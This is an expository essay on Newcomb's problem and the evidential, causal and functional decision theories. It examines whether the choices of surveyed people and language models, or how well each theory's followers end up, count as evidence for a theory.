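# Do Agents' Choices Count as Evidence for a Decision Theory?

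## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment to which two leading theories of rational choice give opposite answers, and after more than fifty years philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. Researchers have put this problem and others like it to students, the general public and, more recently, language models. Their choices were split between the two theories' recommendations. Whether such choices could count as evidence for a theory depends on exactly what the problem is and what the theories recommend.

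### The problem

You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever money you find. Before you arrived, a predictor studied you and predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. The predictor is usually right, and the contents of the boxes are now fixed. You know all of this, and you want as much money as you can get.

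| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party that he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick worked on it in his dissertation and in 1969 published the essay that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

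Later versions of the problem change some of its details. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in the original, and that Nozick specified "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no figure for its accuracy. They use 90 percent, and other writers use 95 or 99.

### Two arguments

The case for two-boxing comes from comparing the choices within each column of the table. If the million is in the closed box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, so it "dominates" one-boxing regardless of how likely each column is.

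A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the argument for taking both boxes with an example. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. The friend will signal "both" whether the closed box is empty or full. You know the advice before you get it, so you may as well follow it even if you have no such friend.

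The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Whichever choice you make, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it. You will therefore almost certainly leave with $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the closed box, so one-boxers end up richer on the whole.

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's March 1974 column in *Scientific American*, included Nozick's comments on readers' letters about the puzzle. Many readers thought they had found the flaw in the dominance argument, and they had a point, because dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. For example, a student might reason that she will either pass or fail, that studying is a nuisance in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She ignores that studying makes passing more likely. To block this mistake, the readers proposed using dominance only when the probabilities of the states,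 here passing and failing, do not vary with the act.

Nozick had stated that rule in the original essay and then rejected it. His counterexample concerns a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a bent for scholarship. The man would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene, so, following the rule, he takes up baseball. Nozick thought this "perfectly wild", since the man's parentage was fixed long ago and no career can alter it. On this view, a choice should depend on how acts influence the state of the world rather than on how they change our estimate of it. Nozick did warn against relying too heavily on the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them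 differently, and anyone who offers a parallel has to show that it is not.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each of the two arguments has since grown into a general theory. In both theories, an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability the agent should use.

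Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state S given that one does the act A. Writing u(A, S) for the value of doing A in state S, the evidential value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The best act by this measure is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. Where the states lie outside the agent's influence, as the contents of the closed box do, its formula is

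U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

There are several ways to extend this to cases where acts do affect the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain if one were to do A, while David Lewis built the causal facts into the description of the states. These versions agree in Newcomb's problem. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) expresses the contrast between EDT and CDT in notation that statisticians may find familiar. EDT maximises the average utility among agents who in fact do the act, and CDT maximises the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made agents do it.

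Now let the predictor be right 90 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. EDT gives:

- V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. For CDT, let q be your probability that the million is already in the box:

- U(one box) = q × $1,000,000
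- U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy may affect your estimate of q. Someone who is sure they will one-box will put it at 0.9, and someone who is sure they will two-box will put it at 0.1, but CDT advises both to take the extra $1,000.

### How accurate the predictor must be

The theories can conflict even when the predictor is mediocre. Call the possible prize in the closed box M, the sure sum K and the predictor's accuracy R. EDT recommends one-boxing when

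R × M > (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 − R) × M + K. Collecting the terms in R gives 2R × M > M + K, and so

R > (1 + K/M) / 2

With prizes of a million and a thousand, the threshold accuracy is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same expression and concluded that a very poor predictor will do. Nozick had supposed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take only one.

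Few experimenters can afford a million dollars, so the ratio of the two sums matters a good deal when comparing experiments. A smaller ratio raises the threshold and shrinks the difference between the two acts' evidential values. The last two columns below give those values, in multiples of the sure sum, for a predictor who is right 60 percent of the time.

| M ÷ K | Accuracy above which EDT one-boxes | V(one box) at 60% | V(two boxes) at 60% |
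|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 600 | 401 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 60 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the bottom row, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, so a subject who does so has not sided with either theory. These figures also assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. For most people, a million dollars is less than a thousand times as valuable as a thousand dollars, which raises the threshold somewhat, as Lewis noted.

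"Ninety percent accurate" is also ambiguous. Suppose 90 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor always predicts two-boxing. It is right about 90 people in 100 but wrong about every one-boxer. The closed box is always empty, so EDT recommends taking both. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the average of two rates, the accuracy among one-boxers and the accuracy among two-boxers, exceeds the threshold, and here that average is one half.

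The predictor must also be accurate for you, given everything you know about yourself. Neal illustrates this with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle is right 99 percent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates in the audience jeer at anyone who takes one box. She can infer from this that the oracle left her box empty. Once she knows that, she is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, although everyone watching thinks she is, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

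### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal, agrees with EDT that you should take one box, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them, because both compute the same function. A good predictor likewise has a model of how you decide. When you ask what would follow if your reasoning led you to take both boxes, you should suppose that the model reached the same conclusion.

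### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT give the same answer to Newcomb's problem, but a medical case can separate them. In this case, a lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, nearly always gives them cancer, while smoking itself does not cause cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. You must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether you have the lesion.

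The payoffs have the same structure as in Newcomb's problem, with "smoke" in place of "take both". CDT recommends smoking because it is pleasant and does no harm. EDT, in its simplest form, recommends abstaining. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which smoking adds 1 unit of value, cancer subtracts 10, and you think cancer is 80 percent likely if you smoke and 20 percent likely if you do not. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. This looks like a bad result for EDT, because abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer and only avoids evidence that you will get it.

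Defenders of EDT answer with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, you can notice the desire, and giving in to it then tells you nothing more about the lesion. Once you take the desire into account, the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears, and EDT allows you to smoke. The same move can yield a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so not every version of EDT one-boxes, although the standard one does.

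FDT recommends smoking. A lesion does not model your reasoning, so there is no reason to imagine it changing with your conclusion. Causal theorists object that the two cases are alike, and that if abstaining is foolish then so is one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a test that a causal theorist can apply. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to one-box if it takes effect before the prediction, but will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not improve the odds of survival. This shows that the cases differ while the agent can still affect the prediction. A causal theorist can accept that and deny that they still differ once the boxes are full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position, on which it is rational to make oneself into a one-boxer beforehand even though one-boxing is irrational.

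### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the twin version, you play against an exact copy of yourself, or someone who reasons the same way. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000. If you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

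CDT recommends defecting, because your choice has no effect on your twin's. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, EDT because your cooperation is strong evidence that your twin cooperates too, and FDT because the same reasoning determines both choices.

Lewis argued that this prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, one for each player. Defecting amounts to taking the sure thousand, and you get the million only if the other player leaves their thousand. The other player acts as the predictor, since one way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica in the same position and watch. The replica need not be a good one, so an ordinary partner who thinks somewhat as you do may be enough. Lewis, a two-boxer who would also have defected, concluded that Newcomb's problem is not just a fantasy, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

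How similar the players must be for EDT to recommend silence again depends on the payoffs. In the chapter's version with prison terms, both players get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner gets eight. If you are 80 percent sure that your partner will do as you do, your expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if you confess, so EDT recommends silence. Below two thirds confidence, EDT recommends confessing. That threshold is much higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem.

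| | CDT | EDT (standard form) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

### What people do and what they ought to do

All three theories are normative, meaning that they concern how people should choose. A theory can fail as a description of how people do choose and still be right about how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives the best-known example. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais found pairs of lotteries over which many people's preferences break the rules of expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Most theorists stopped claiming that people obey those rules but still held that they should. Allais thought that if otherwise sensible people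 choose this way, their choices also count against the norm. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, broke the rules himself when Allais presented him with the lotteries in 1952. After thinking it over, Savage decided that his choices were mistaken and kept his axioms.

Newcomb's problem is in one respect worse off, because it has no accepted answer against which to judge people's choices. Philosophers disagree about it, and so does everyone else. Suppose that many people take one box. They may be responding to a good reason that causal theorists have missed, in which case their choices reflect a fact about rationality that a decision theory should respect. Or they may be swayed by the size of the prize, suspicious of the set-up, or in the habit of treating a sign of good fortune as a way to bring it about. In that case they would take one box whether or not it was rational,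 and we would learn only about how people choose.

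## How a choice could count as evidence that a theory is right

A defender of EDT might welcome a survey in which most people take one box, while a defender of CDT might see the same survey as a measure of how often people go wrong. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, set out both lines of thought step by step. They call the first the Theory Choice Argument:

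1. Choosing to one-box reveals an evidential intuition, meaning one that agrees with EDT.
2. If most people have a particular intuition about how to decide, that is a reason to adopt a normative theory that vindicates it.
3. Most people one-box.
4. So most people have an evidential intuition.
5. So we have a reason to adopt EDT.

The conclusion is modest, since other reasons could outweigh this one. Their companion Evaluation Argument runs the other way, from a theory to a judgement on the choosers:

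1. CDT is correct.
2. If CDT is correct, people should two-box in Newcomb's problem.
3. Most people one-box.
4. So most people make the wrong choice.

Both arguments rely on the premise that most people one-box. Greene and colleagues doubt it, because most participants took one box in their first experiment but both boxes in their second, which used slightly different wording and more comprehension questions.

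Even with a secure majority, the Evaluation Argument would not establish its conclusion. Someone who takes one box because she thinks her choice affects what is in the box has not violated CDT, because CDT recommends one-boxing when the choice has that effect. She has at most misunderstood the set-up. A few causal theorists also reject the argument's second premise. Wolfgang Spohn holds that a person deliberating in front of the boxes is discovering a commitment she had all along. That commitment influenced the predictor, so on his account CDT recommends one box.

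### What one-boxing reveals

Some prominent causal theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper and James Joyce, have accepted that one-boxers have evidential intuitions. But the functional theory of Yudkowsky and Soares also recommends one box, as EDT does. So does its predecessor, which Yudkowsky presented in *Timeless Decision Theory* as reaching its answers "for reasons similar to human intuition". We therefore cannot tell from a single choice of one box which of these theories, if any, the chooser is following.

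According to Greene and colleagues, Dilip Ninan goes further in "Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem" (2014), arguing that one-boxers may have no evidential intuition at all. He reasons that anyone facing such a successful predictor should give at least a little credence to the idea that their choice affects what is in the box, and that this is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

It is easy to work out how little. Let c be your probability that your choice settles the contents, so that taking one box puts the million there and taking both leaves the box empty. Otherwise the contents are already fixed, and the million is there with probability q whatever you do. With M for the possible prize and K for the sure sum, CDT gives

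U(one box) = c × M + (1 − c) × q × M

U(two boxes) = (1 − c) × q × M + K

Both lines have the same q term, so one-boxing is better whenever c > K/M. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that means any credence c above one in a thousand.

This also suggests a way to tell the suspicious causal reasoner from the evidential one. If the prize is cut to ten times the sure sum and the predictor is still right 90 percent of the time, EDT still recommends taking one box. A causal reasoner now needs a suspicion above 10 percent to take one box, so someone who had been one-boxing on a 1 percent suspicion should switch to taking both.

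Some philosophers think such suspicions are reasonable. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes McKay's view that the predictor's record "undermines your belief that your choice can have no causal influence", and that you might come to suspect clever cheating. Slezak replies that McKay cannot rewrite the story, which stipulates a link that no cause explains. That is a fair point about the puzzle, but it does not help much with interpreting real people's choices, because they may not believe what the story stipulates.

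Ninan also compares Newcomb's problem with medical cases such as the smoking lesion, which have the same structure. People who feel drawn to one-boxing do not feel drawn to give up smoking to avoid evidence of a lesion. If an evidential rule explained why they feel drawn to one-boxing, it should also have made them feel drawn to give up smoking.

This argument has some force against EDT in its standard form, though an evidential theorist can reply with the tickle defence, on which EDT allows smoking too. We can't use the combination of one-boxing and smoking to decide between FDT and CDT. FDT recommends it, and so does CDT for someone who half suspects that she can influence the predictor but doesn't suspect that she can influence a lesion.

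Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes another reason to doubt that one-boxers are evidential reasoners. When Schwarz taught the puzzle to undergraduates, some were one-boxers and some were two-boxers. The class then considered a version in which both boxes are transparent. Surprisingly, after some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning supported taking one box there as well, even with the money in plain view.

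EDT normally recommends taking both boxes in that version. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains, you already know the contents, so your decision no longer tells you anything about them, and only the extra $1,000 is left to consider. The students instead argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the predictor puts the million in the box. Schwarz agrees that committing before the prediction would be good, but thinks that a person who had truly done so would later be carrying out a plan and not making a decision.

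This case calls for caution because Schwarz gives no numbers and the students reached their view in discussion with a teacher. It is also not quite settled what EDT recommends when the boxes are transparent, since *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) contains a formal model in which it recommends taking one box even then. Still, the students gave a reason about commitment, and a count of their choices in the ordinary problem would have classified them as evidential reasoners.

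### Whether a common intuition is a reason

Even if most people have an evidential intuition, the Theory Choice Argument still needs the premise that a common intuition supports a theory that vindicates it. Decision theorists often proceed as if this premise is true. Causal theorists appeal to the thought that the money is either in the box or not, and Nozick argued in 1993 that a single theory should combine causal and evidential considerations, partly because Newcomb's problem elicits both intuitions.

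The usual defence of this practice is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman proposed for rules of inference and John Rawls later named. We start with judgements about particular cases and look for general rules that fit them. Where a rule and a judgement conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep, until the rules and judgements agree. They then justify each other. A decision theorist might start from the judgements that one should smoke in the lesion case and cooperate with one's twin, and then look for a theory that implies both.

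Stich and Nisbett, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), thought that psychology had refuted Goodman's account. Experiments had shown that people accept plainly invalid inferences and the rules behind them. In the gambler's fallacy, for example, someone may believe that black is due after a run of red and endorse the general rule that luck evens out. They find no conflict between the judgement and the rule, so the two are in equilibrium. The rule is therefore justified on Goodman's account, even though it is a bad rule.

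L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary intuitions the following year in "Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?" (abstract on PhilArchive). Psychologists who call an answer a fallacy rely on some standard of correct reasoning. Cohen argued that this standard gets its authority from people's own intuitions, organized into a coherent system. On his view, experiments can show that people make mistakes through inattention or a misleading question, much as fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes, but not that their underlying competence is faulty, because that competence is the source of the standard.

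Cohen's argument is of limited help with Newcomb's problem. If people's intuitions set the standard, we need to know whose, because intuitions about the problem conflict. Stich, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argued that reflective equilibrium cannot choose between people who reason in different ways. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Collected Papers, Volume 2* describes him as asking whether the intuitions should be those of ordinary people, analytic philosophers, Westerners in general, East Asians or the Yanomami. A thoughtful one-boxer and a thoughtful two-boxer may each reach an equilibrium, and the method gives neither a reason to change their mind.

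A more recent objection would apply even if everyone agreed. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, points out that judging that one should take an act means judging that there are good reasons for it, so the judgement cannot itself be a further reason. It can help us find those reasons, but we should then assess them on their own merits. For example, DiGiovanni finds it obvious that one should smoke in the lesion case, apparently because deciding is not about "managing the news". Cooperating with one's twin seems just as obvious, apparently because the twin is logically guaranteed to do the same. But acting on that guarantee looks a lot like managing the news. Someone who simply fits a theory to both judgements may never notice the tension between the reasons behind them.

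DiGiovanni allows that an intuition might be a sign of good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. We trust such signs in other fields because we can check them. A chess player, for example, soon finds out whether a hunch was right. In decision theory, intuitions about disputed cases have no comparable track record, and DiGiovanni places the burden of proof on anyone who relies on them.

Despite these objections, the history of Allais's lotteries suggests that an experiment can bear on a normative theory. In *The logic of normative falsification*, Guala (2001) reconstructs the dispute between Allais and the defenders of expected-utility theory. They disagreed partly about what makes a decision rational and how to justify a norm, and Guala argues that this part of the dispute was crucial in making the lotteries count as refuting evidence.

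Under a test Savage proposed in 1954, anyone whose preferences still violate a principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify that principle. Allais complained that Savage had presented the lotteries without the theory that made sense of the choices, so the choices were bound to look like mistakes. On this approach, a choice begins to count as evidence only when the chooser stands by it on reflection and can give a rationale that is not itself a confusion. One-boxing has several possible rationales, but most surveys do not ask which of them, if any, the chooser accepts. Testing whether people stand by their choices after reading the arguments takes separate experiments.

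### Choices as a measuring instrument

An intuition need not justify a theory in order to be evidence for it. A thermometer reading does not make the room warm, but it is good evidence of warmth because it would probably have been different in a cold room. We can ask the same about one-boxing, and the likelihood ratio gives the answer:

likelihood ratio = P(the observed choices, if one-boxing is rational) ÷ P(the same choices, if it is not)

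Your new odds for a claim should be your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

These probabilities are unusual, because nobody can observe a world where one-boxing is irrational and count the one-boxers there. They express how sensitive we think people are to the reasons. Similarly, most experts' belief in an unproved mathematical conjecture doesn't affect whether it is true, but their belief is informative if they would probably have thought otherwise had the conjecture been false.

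Here is an invented example. Suppose that people one-box 65 percent of the time if one-boxing is rational and 60 percent of the time if it is not. We ask 40 people who choose independently, and 26 of them take one box. Each one-boxer multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.60, or about 1.08, and each two-boxer by 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. Together they give

(0.65 / 0.60)^26 × (0.35 / 0.40)^14 ≈ 1.24

Someone who began 50 percent confident that one-boxing is rational should move to about 55 percent, a very small shift given that nearly two thirds of the sample agreed.

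The example also shows that a majority for one-boxing need not be evidence in its favor. If 25 of the 40 had taken one box, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1. If 24 had, it would have been 0.81, so a 60 percent majority would have been slight evidence against one-boxing. The question in the Theory Choice Argument is whether most people one-box, but the evidence depends on whether more people one-box than would if one-boxing were a mistake.

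The result depends heavily on the assumed rates, as the table shows for the same 26 one-boxers and 14 two-boxers.

| One-boxers if it is rational | One-boxers if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | about 160 |
| 65% | 60% | 1.24 |
| 65% | 65% | 1 |
| 60% | 65% | 0.81 |

When the two rates are equal, a sample of any size leaves the odds unchanged, because each chooser multiplies them by 1. When the rates differ even slightly, a large sample can give a very large ratio. With rates of 65 and 60 percent, 260 one-boxers among 400 people give a ratio of about 8, and 2,600 among 4,000 give a ratio of more than a billion. We shouldn't conclude that a poll of 4,000 people could settle the dispute, because the calculation assumes that the choosers are independent and treats the two rates as known, when we have only guessed them.

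### Shared causes of error

Independence here means that, once we know whether one-boxing is rational, learning one person's choice doesn't help us predict another's. Anything else that pushes many people toward the same choice breaks this condition, such as a misleading phrase in the question, a habit of thought common to nearly everyone, or a teacher with strong views.

The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* describes such a case on Less Wrong, an online forum where Newcomb's problem is a popular topic. Almost all of the forum's posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. The post suggests that this one-sided reading, together with social pressure, may explain some of the members' preference for one box. If a thousand people have been persuaded by the same few essays, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essays'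 arguments. The same is true of two-boxers who learned the problem from the same lecturers.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If the correlation between any two of n people's choices is r, the sample provides about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, the 40 people in the invented example count as about eight independent people, and the ratio drops from 1.24 to roughly 1.04. At that correlation, even a sample of millions would count as no more than ten.

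A more varied sample helps only if the cause of the error also varies. People from ten countries who all read the same confusing description will share whatever confusion it produces, so the experimenter has to change the description.

### Debunking explanations

A debunking explanation names a cause that would lead people to one-box whether or not one-boxing were rational. If that cause fully accounts for their choices, people would one-box at the same rate in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their choices are not evidence either way. They would be evidence against one-boxing only if people were more likely to one-box when it was a mistake. Debunking does not affect the other arguments for or against one-boxing.

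Responsiveness to reasons can also be partial. Suppose, in another invented example, that one person in five responds to the reasons, and that 90 percent of them one-box if one-boxing is rational and 30 percent if it is not. A single one-boxer from this group gives a ratio of 3. The other four in five follow an irrelevant habit and one-box 65 percent of the time either way. The rates in the whole population are then 70 and 58 percent, so a one-boxer picked at random gives a ratio of only 1.2. Finding a way to identify the responsive fifth, or to switch off the habit, would help much more than a larger sample.

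Psychologists have found that people overestimate their influence in situations that have nothing to do with decision theory. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had people take part in a voodoo hex. Participants were more likely to believe that they had harmed the victim if the experimenters had first induced them to think ill of that person. In another study, people watching someone shoot baskets were more likely to feel that they had influenced his success if they had first had positive thoughts about it. An illusion of influence is therefore a credible explanation of one-boxing, though these studies do not show that it affects people's choices in Newcomb's problem.

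Theories other than evidential decision theory could also lose support if the choices that favor them rest on an illusion. Many people feel that it matters whether the predictor is infallible or merely very good. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed argues that this feeling is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. If he is right, someone who one-boxes only against a perfect predictor gives little support to a theory that makes the same distinction. Slezak goes further and treats the whole puzzle as an illusion with no right answer, in which case neither one-boxing nor two-boxing could be evidence for a theory of rational choice.

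Greene and colleagues favour explaining one-boxing by a tacit rule of thumb. On their account, people treat very strongly correlated things as causally connected, often without consciously believing that they are. An evidential theorist could accept this explanation without treating one-boxing as a mistake. A person who acts on the correlation without believing in any causal link is doing what EDT recommends, provided that the correlation holds given everything else the person knows. Anyone who calls this a mistake because the link is not causal is assuming that CDT is right.

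To avoid begging the question, a debunker has to show that the habit also operates where both sides agree it misleads people, or that it fails to follow the evidence in the way EDT requires. The medical cases are an obvious test, but they also count against the rule-of-thumb explanation. If people treated every strong correlation as causal, they should want to give up smoking in the lesion case, and by Ninan's account they do not. One possible reason is that we are told what produces the correlation in the lesion case, while many versions of Newcomb's problem leave the predictor's success unexplained. If so, explaining how the predictor works should reduce one-boxing, even if the predictor is no less accurate.

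## Whether agents who follow a theory end up better off

People's choices are one possible kind of evidence for a decision theory. Another is how well people do when they follow it. In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants as much money as possible, and one-boxers get far more than two-boxers.

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. When Lewis wrote *Why Ain'cha Rich?* in 1981, one-boxers were already taunting two-boxers about this difference by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

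These averages are the evidential values of the two acts. As Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, anyone who says that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return has therefore already assumed EDT. Wells instead restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT end up richer, on average, than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is rational and CDT's is not. The difference in wealth follows from the description of the problem, so no trial is needed to establish it, and the dispute is over how to explain it.

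### Who was offered the million

Causal theorists explain this differently. They say that most two-boxers never had a million dollars available to them. Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", because the choice does not cause the payment. A typical two-boxer chose $1,000 over nothing, while a typical one-boxer chose $1,000,000 over $1,001,000.

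*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put a million dollars in your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Refusing it now will not change your bank balance.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer propose a fairer comparison, in which both players face full boxes equally often. These are the averages when the predictor is right 90 percent of the time:

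| How often the million is there | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as one-boxers find | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 10%, as two-boxers find | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The taunt compares $900,000 in the top row with $101,000 in the bottom row. Within each row, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

Wells describes a case where this kind of reply is plainly right. An observer puts a million dollars in the closed box if you have blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box, and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue gets rich only because of eye color, and gives up $1,000 every time by leaving the open box. Wells thinks one-boxers are in Blue's position, except that the predictor can detect some property of their brains instead of their eye color.

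The comparison is imperfect. Blue knows the color of his own eyes, so his choice gives him no new evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends that he take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, you do not know whether you have the relevant property, and your choice is evidence about it. An evidentialist can accept Wells's verdict on Blue and still think this difference matters.

Lewis thought that the argument over riches ended in a standoff. He had hoped to show that, on anyone's theory, a predictor could make irrational people rich, by imagining one who rewards whatever choice EDT counts as irrational. But the story contradicts itself. If you know that the predictor richly rewards a certain choice, making that choice is good evidence that you will be rich, so EDT counts it as rational. An evidentialist therefore never has to admit that an irrational choice predictably makes people rich.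 Bales also argues, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that the argument over riches does not resolve the debate.

Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, is not persuaded by the causalist reply. Schwarz reports in a blog post, also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, that Ahmed agrees taking both boxes is best given what is in them, but thinks this "looks beside the point". Ahmed argues that causalists simply have an intuition that it matters what would happen if you acted otherwise, and that they stick to it even though people who ignore such considerations consistently do better. Schwarz answers that, by the same reasoning, you should fly first class, because people who fly first class tend to be rich and anyone can decide to buy the ticket.

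In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), Ahmed disputes the claim that two-boxers lacked an opportunity to get the million. He starts with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous in the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon, Black, has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern of brain activity that must occur before Jones can decide to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so Black never acts. Many philosophers would still say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

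Ahmed then replaces the voting machine with one that pays money. One button pays $1,000 and the other pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede pressing the second button, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem, and pressing the second button corresponds to one-boxing. Nothing stops Jones from pressing it. By the standard philosophers apply to the voting case, he has no opportunity to press it *without* getting the million. It seems to follow that he has an opportunity to get the million, so if he takes the $1,000 instead, he can't complain that he never had the chance.

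This is a problem only for causalists who accept that standard. Others can say that Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, but that commits them to a side in the debate about free will.

### When evidentialists finish behind

Followers of EDT end up poorer than other agents in some problems, which counts against treating wealth as evidence that EDT is right. When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, followers of EDT and followers of CDT take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find only the $1,000, while someone who would leave the $1,000 usually finds the million.

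In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which causalists seem to do better than evidentialists. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game you must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet.

| | If told you will win | If told you will lose | Average per game |
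|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10%) | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 (10% of games) | −$1 (90%) | −$0.70 |

EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox whatever the predictor tells you, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. But people who always follow this advice lose an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius held that causalists would bet on the Yankees and gain that much instead.

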